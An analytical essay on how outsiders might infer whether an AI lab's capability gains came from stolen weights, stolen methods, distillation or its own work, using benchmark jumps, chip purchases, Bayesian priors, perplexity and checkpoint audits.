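Distillation probably explains a good part of the recent gains in coding and tool use, but little of the low cost of V3's pretraining. The evidence suggests that the low cost came from V3's mixture-of-experts design and the normal fall in training costs. There is much less evidence about K3, because the figure for its training compute is missing.

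### What outsiders cannot establish

CNAS says a lab could measure the effect of distillation directly by training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Analysts don't have the model, its training data or the distilled data, which is scattered over many American servers. Even if they did, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

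Analysts can't infer the effect of distillation from test scores either. Chinese models come closest to American ones on tests of coding, science and mathematics, and lag further on abstract puzzles such as the ARC-AGI benchmark. This could mean that skills in technical subjects are easier to distil. CNAS accepts that Chinese labs may equally have chosen to use their limited compute on the skills that customers pay for.

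The speed of progress is also inconclusive. The analyst scaling01 found that the leading Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and considered whether this marked the start of large-scale distillation. But followers may have an easier task, and labs can train specifically for well-known tests. scaling01 also looked at the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, which favours labs whose risky bets had paid off.

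Stolen methods would be the hardest to find. The published record shows that DeepSeek developed some of its methods openly, and Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy them almost at once. The record can't show whether DeepSeek also received an unpublished idea from an American lab, because the gain one stolen method might bring would be too small to distinguish from the uncertainty about token counts and the leader's own compute.

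## Which explanation each pattern of compute and results fits

Outsiders who cannot examine a lab's model can still compare the lab's records of test scores and chips. The table lists seven patterns they might find. A pattern favours an explanation if it would be more common under that explanation than under the others, but the explanation may still be improbable. If weight theft is rare, most labs that show a pattern favouring it will not have stolen weights.

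| Pattern | Explanation it favours | Strongest competitor | What would help separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump with flat compute | Stolen weights | New post-training methods, or undeclared chips | A lineage test |
| Sudden jump after a proportionately large run | Independent work | Stolen methods | Documents or code from the lab |
| Steady climb at unusual efficiency | Stolen methods, with continued access | Good research by the lab itself | Whether the climb slows when the leader tightens its security |
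| Jump followed by a plateau | Stolen weights, taken once | One very large run, or a chip shortage | How good the lab's next self-trained model is |
| Gains a few months after each rival release | Distillation | Copying ideas that show in the product | Which skills improve |
| Match to a model the victim never released | Stolen weights | Unauthorised use of that model | The victim's access logs |
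| More inference chips without a training run | Stolen weights, weakly | More customers, or a free open-weight model | Which model the chips run |

### How large a jump has to be

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lab at the frontier should gain about 7 points in six months. But the scores are uncertain. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, and those 5 points equal more than four months of progress at that rate. A lab that seems to gain 10 points in six months may therefore be no faster than the frontier.

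The normal rate of progress also changes. Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. An investigator who still expected the old pace would have seen several labs seem to jump ahead at once. Comparing a lab with other labs over the same months is safer than comparing it with its own past.

Labs release models every few weeks or months, as scaling01 points out, so steady progress looks like a series of sudden jumps. The analyst prefers to fit smooth lines through the scores but admits that this hides real breaks in the trend, which someone looking for theft needs to see.

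Labs also hold models back. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to the Chinese AI news site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. If Anthropic released only the last of the three, outsiders would see one jump instead of the three smaller steps its staff saw. Holding models back can also make a rival seem to catch up, and scaling01 thought this was the most likely reason Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked so close to the American frontier.

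Errors in the compute figures can be even larger. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind its models, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Suppose analysts credit the leader with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it used 8 × 10²⁵, and a rival soon matches the leader's score with 4 × 10²⁵. The rival would look 10 times as efficient as the leader but would really be only twice as efficient. Nobody outside Anthropic can check McCandlish's statement, but it suggests that some labs have looked suspiciously efficient only because outsiders overestimated the leader's compute.

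### A jump without new pretraining or theft

OpenAI's first reasoning models show how much a lab can improve its models without a new pretraining run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), compared models by their pretraining loss, which is lower the better a pretrained model predicts text. He notes that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The figures below come from a Chinese news report on his article, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores are on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI index.

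| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI gained 15.5 points between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December. At the pace of non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, it would have gained about 3.5. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o1 but scored lower. Anthropic's score rose from 130 to 140 across Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, whose losses were almost the same.

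A better recipe for reinforcement learning could therefore give a lab with a modest number of chips a large jump in results. The lab might have invented the recipe, stolen it, or copied the idea from a product. OpenAI was the first to release a reasoning model, so it had no obvious rival to steal the recipe from.

### The probability of weight theft after a jump

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after a pattern is seen. It requires a prior for each explanation (its probability before anyone sees the pattern) and a likelihood (how often the pattern would appear if the explanation were true). The numbers in this example are illustrative.

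Suppose the prior probability is 2% for stolen weights, 18% for stolen methods and 80% for everything else, including independent work, distillation and undeclared chips. The lab's results then jump suddenly while its compute stays flat. A lab that stole weights might show this pattern 60% of the time, and would otherwise keep the model hidden or lack the chips to run it well. A lab that stole methods would show it only 2% of the time, because stolen methods usually require a new training run. Under the other explanations, the pattern would appear 5% of the time.

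| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0120 | 22% |
| Stolen methods | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.0036 | 6% |
| Everything else | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0400 | 72% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.0556. The jump makes weight theft about 11 times as probable as before, but the other explanations together remain more than three times as probable as weight theft.

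Suppose investigators run a lineage test and get a match that is 100 times more likely if the weights came from the victim. A test achieves about this ratio if it finds most descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models. Multiplying the product for stolen weights by 100 gives 1.2, against 0.0436 for the other two explanations together, so the probability of weight theft rises to about 96%.

That figure assumes that only shared weights produce matches, which may not hold for tests that compare wrong answers. Suppose a quarter of the "everything else" cases come from labs that trained heavily on the victim's answers, and half of those cases also match. If the test finds 90% of real descendants, the probability of weight theft is about 67%. Comparing the weights directly should avoid this problem, because a distilled student has its own weights.

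The prior for weight theft matters a great deal. The next table changes only that prior and keeps the ratio between stolen methods and everything else the same.

| Prior for weight theft | After the jump | After the jump and a lineage match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 57% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 87% |
| 2% | 22% | 96% |
| 10% | 60% | 99% |

A 2% prior that a stolen model is behind a given release is defensible but very uncertain. In a poll at AI security workshops, Dean found strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. If that meant an 80% chance over five years, the chance would be about 28% a year. Suppose the thief's country had six leading labs, each with two major releases a year, and the stolen model was equally likely to be behind any of those releases. The chance for a single release would then be about 2%. The figure would be lower if the state kept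 the model secret, and higher for a lab with close ties to an intelligence service.

Dean's forecasts also suggest that 18% may be too low a prior for stolen methods. He expected about 2,000 employees of the leading American company to have access to important recent methods in 2026, and up to 1% of them, or 20 people, to be passing information to China. He took his starting rate, 0.5%, from the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. But a higher prior for stolen methods changes the probability of weight theft very little. If the priors were 50% for stolen methods, 2% for weight theft and 48% for everything else, the probability of weight theft after the jump would be 26%.

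The probability of weight theft depends more on how often labs that have stolen nothing show this pattern. It would be 9% if they showed the pattern 15% of the time instead of 5%, and 51% if they showed it 1% of the time. The history of reasoning models is a reason to lean towards the higher rate, at least when a new post-training method has just appeared.

### Steady climbs, plateaus and quick followers

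A steady climb is harder to interpret than a jump. In the worked compute example, an apparent efficiency between 0.33 and 1 could be explained by either an informant or good independent research, and stolen methods alone could not raise it above 1.

How fast a lab's scores rise is also a poor guide to theft. A lab improves faster than the leader only while its chip supply grows faster or its methods catch up, and its methods can catch up whether or not it steals any. scaling01 fitted a trend to each lab's scores on the Epoch AI index and found that Z.AI was gaining 16.2 points a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. These trends rest on few models, so they are weak evidence that Z.AI is improving faster than OpenAI, a much richer company. Anthropic's rate was 25 points a year with Claude Mythos Preview in the data and 18 without it, so one release can move a trend by more than the 1.9-point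 difference between Z.AI and OpenAI.

Plateaus are common among honest labs. *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb tracked 324 open-weight models, of which only 23 scored higher than every earlier one. Even OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though its models became far more capable in that time. A shortage of chips can also end a run of good releases.

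A drop in scores would be a stronger sign of weight theft than a plateau, because the first model a thief trains for itself may be weaker than the one it stole, as in the worked example. The comparison should be between flagships, since honest labs often release small, cheap models that score below their best. A flagship with a new layout and a lower score, released a year after an unexplained jump in scores, would be hard to explain if the lab had trained the earlier model itself.

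A gain that follows a rival's release can easily be a coincidence, because American labs release strong models so often that almost any Chinese release comes soon after one. According to yaroslavvb's calculations, the lag between an open-weight model and the closed model it equalled ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. A two-month lag is too short for a new three-month pretraining run. If the rival's release did cause the gain, the lab must have made it in post-training, through distillation or by copying an idea.

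The order of events can separate distillation from stolen methods, because a lab can't distill a rival's model before it can query that model. If the lab releases a model with a new skill before the rival does, or on the same day, a leak from inside the rival or an independent discovery is more likely than distillation. Gains from distillation should also shrink once the rival blocks the lab's accounts.

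### Unreleased models and chips that only run models

If a rival's model matched one of Anthropic's unreleased models, distillation through ordinary customer accounts could not explain the match, because no customer had access. This pattern therefore supports weight theft more strongly than any other, but only if the models share errors, odd habits or weights, not just a similar average score. Only Anthropic could make that comparison.

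Three other explanations would remain. Someone might have used the unreleased model without permission, as a Discord group did with Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic had limited it to about 40 companies. A contractor with lawful access might have saved its answers. Or the rival might have distilled a released model that shares its pretraining with the unreleased one. OpenAI may have such a pair, since the LessWrong commenter gw suspects that the model that solved OpenAI's Navier–Stokes problem was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. An investigator should therefore look for traits that the unreleased model doesn't share with any released one.

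A rise in inference chips without a training run is much weaker evidence of stolen weights. A lab that has just gained customers needs more inference chips, and so does a ministry that wants to run Kimi K3 on its own servers. To outsiders, these chips would look the same if they were running a stolen copy of Claude. Chips that outsiders class as inference chips may also be used for training, because in reinforcement learning the model has to produce a great many attempts for the lab to grade.

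The pattern would be more interesting in an organisation with no customers and no published model, if its work had suddenly improved in a way the best open-weight models could not explain.

### When the lab buys its chips

An investigator should check whether a lab's chips arrived early enough to train the new model. If pretraining takes about three months, and installing the chips and post-training the model take another two or three, chips that arrive half a year or more before a jump in results could have trained the model behind it. An early purchase in proportion to the jump therefore fits independent work or stolen methods. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need about 43,000 chips that each sustain 300 trillion FLOP a second.

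A lab that stole weights could buy that many chips as cover, but claiming that its training run had been small would be cheaper. At the $32,000 a chip implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek's servers, the chips would cost about $1.4 billion.

Chips that arrive in the last weeks before a jump are too late for most of the pretraining. If 10,000 of them were installed six weeks before the release, they could have contributed at most 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the example run. The lab may have bought them for reinforcement learning or to serve customers. A lab preparing to run a stolen model would also buy chips then. This timing is therefore the most compatible with weight theft, but it is weak evidence on its own.

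Chip purchases after the jump in results are the least informative, since any lab with a popular new model needs chips to serve it. A lab that stole weights might buy fewer chips than an honest lab, because it can serve the model on chips it would otherwise have kept for training.

All of this assumes that outsiders can see the lab's chips. If a lab secretly rented 43,000 chips abroad for three months, its results would jump while its known compute stayed flat. If the rental then ended, perhaps because the United States had tightened its rules, its results would also plateau. Both patterns are signs of weight theft, even though this lab would have stolen nothing. A lineage test could clear the lab, because its model would have its own weights. Measuring power use might also help, since the run would draw about 60 megawatts for three months at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.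 But investigators would have to know which data centre to watch, and a busy inference service of the same size would draw as much power.

Outsiders often don't know when a training run took place. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the commentary blog Tech Trenches, pointed out that both dates came only from Anthropic's own documents. Anthropic had just listed its shares, so false statements to investors would have carried legal risks, which gave it more reason to be accurate than private labs have.

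### Perplexity as a check on pretraining

Test scores mix the effects of pretraining and post-training. Base-model perplexity measures pretraining alone. To calculate it, researchers take text the model has not seen, ask it to predict each token from the ones before, and note the probability p that it gave to the token that really came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

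This is the same quantity as pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the figures for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 and proposed that labs use the measure to agree on safety limits. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and a model at 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's systems began to solve open mathematical problems, gave it 47%.

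Combined with compute, perplexity can separate some explanations for a jump:

| Explanation | Perplexity | Visible pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Usually falls | None |
| Undeclared chips | Falls | None |
| Distillation or better post-training | About the same | None |
| Better pretraining methods, stolen or independent | Falls | Yes |

If a lab's scores jumped but its perplexity stayed the same, the most likely cause would be distillation or better post-training. If its perplexity fell without a visible training run, the main candidates would be stolen weights, undeclared chips and someone else's open-weight model, and a lineage test would be needed to tell which it was. Perplexity can't show whether a lab stole a method or discovered it, because the method lowers perplexity by the same amount either way.

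The check could also miss a theft. If a lab whose own pretraining was as good as GPT-4o's stole o3, which has almost the same loss as GPT-4o, the lab's scores would leap but its perplexity would hardly change. The stolen model would also be post-trained, and post-trained models usually predict plain text a little worse than their base models do.

OpenAI's own results show that log-perplexity can fall quickly for legitimate reasons. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall of 0.05 would have taken more than two years at the old rate but takes about four months at the new one.

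gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI's acceleration needed no exotic explanation. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of research at once and used compute it had not yet exploited. gw did not claim to be certain of this, only that any other explanation had to be more convincing. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Many people would have suspected theft if a smaller lab had published the same curve.

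The figures for different labs are hard to compare. Faisal (2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*) reports Kaplan's warning that Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted its curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of testing on code, since recent models are trained more heavily on code.

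Outsiders can avoid most of these problems when a lab publishes its pretrained model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion weights each. He corrected for differences between tokenizers and used only text written after every model's training data ended. Web pages, code and a mixture of other texts gave much the same result, which weakens Ord's objection. He also fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch AI index from its perplexity and release date, which explained 90% of the variation.

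At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored about 6.9 points higher, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Better post-training and other advances outside pretraining would account for that gain, which is about half the yearly gain of the best open-weight models. An investigator could use the formula to look for outliers. If a lab's model scored 15 points above a year-old model with the same perplexity, its post-training would be unusually effective, and distillation would be one possible reason. However, many leading open-weight models come from Chinese labs that the US government accuses of distillation, so the average may already include some gains from distillation.

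An average is also too coarse to identify a copy. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar scores, yet nobody takes that as proof that they share weights. Investigators would learn more by comparing two models' losses on each of several thousand passages. If both had unexpectedly low loss on the same passages and unexpectedly high loss on the same others, they would be more likely to share weights or training text.

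OpenAI takes its test text from its own private code, so the test could also expose theft of that code. A model trained on the stolen code should predict it far better than the model's performance on other code would suggest. OpenAI could run this check on any rival model with published weights. The check would not detect a rival that read the code and applied its methods without training a model on it.

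### Records that an honest lab can produce

An accused lab has evidence that outsiders lack. Labs save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout pretraining. A lab that trained its own model could show an auditor a series of checkpoints, from random weights to the finished model, with the loss falling along the way. The auditor could restart training from one checkpoint and see whether it led towards the next. A lab that stole the weights would have only the final checkpoint, and faking the earlier ones convincingly might take nearly as much compute as a real training run.

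Checkpoints would be good evidence against weight theft, and the auditor could check for undeclared chips by comparing the length of the run with the chips the lab says it used. Checkpoints would not reveal a stolen method, because training with one produces a normal series. To detect that, the auditor would need the lab's experiment records. Researchers who found a method themselves usually leave behind failed versions, small tests and arguments about settings. If a complete recipe appears in the records with nothing leading up to it, the auditor should ask where it came from, although a new employee could have brought it legally.

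According to IT之家, Kaplan prefers measures such as resident outside auditors to a limit on pretraining loss. He proposed them for safety, but auditors working inside a lab could also examine its checkpoints and experiment records. A thief would have good reason to refuse them, but so would an honest lab that feared the auditors would leak its methods.
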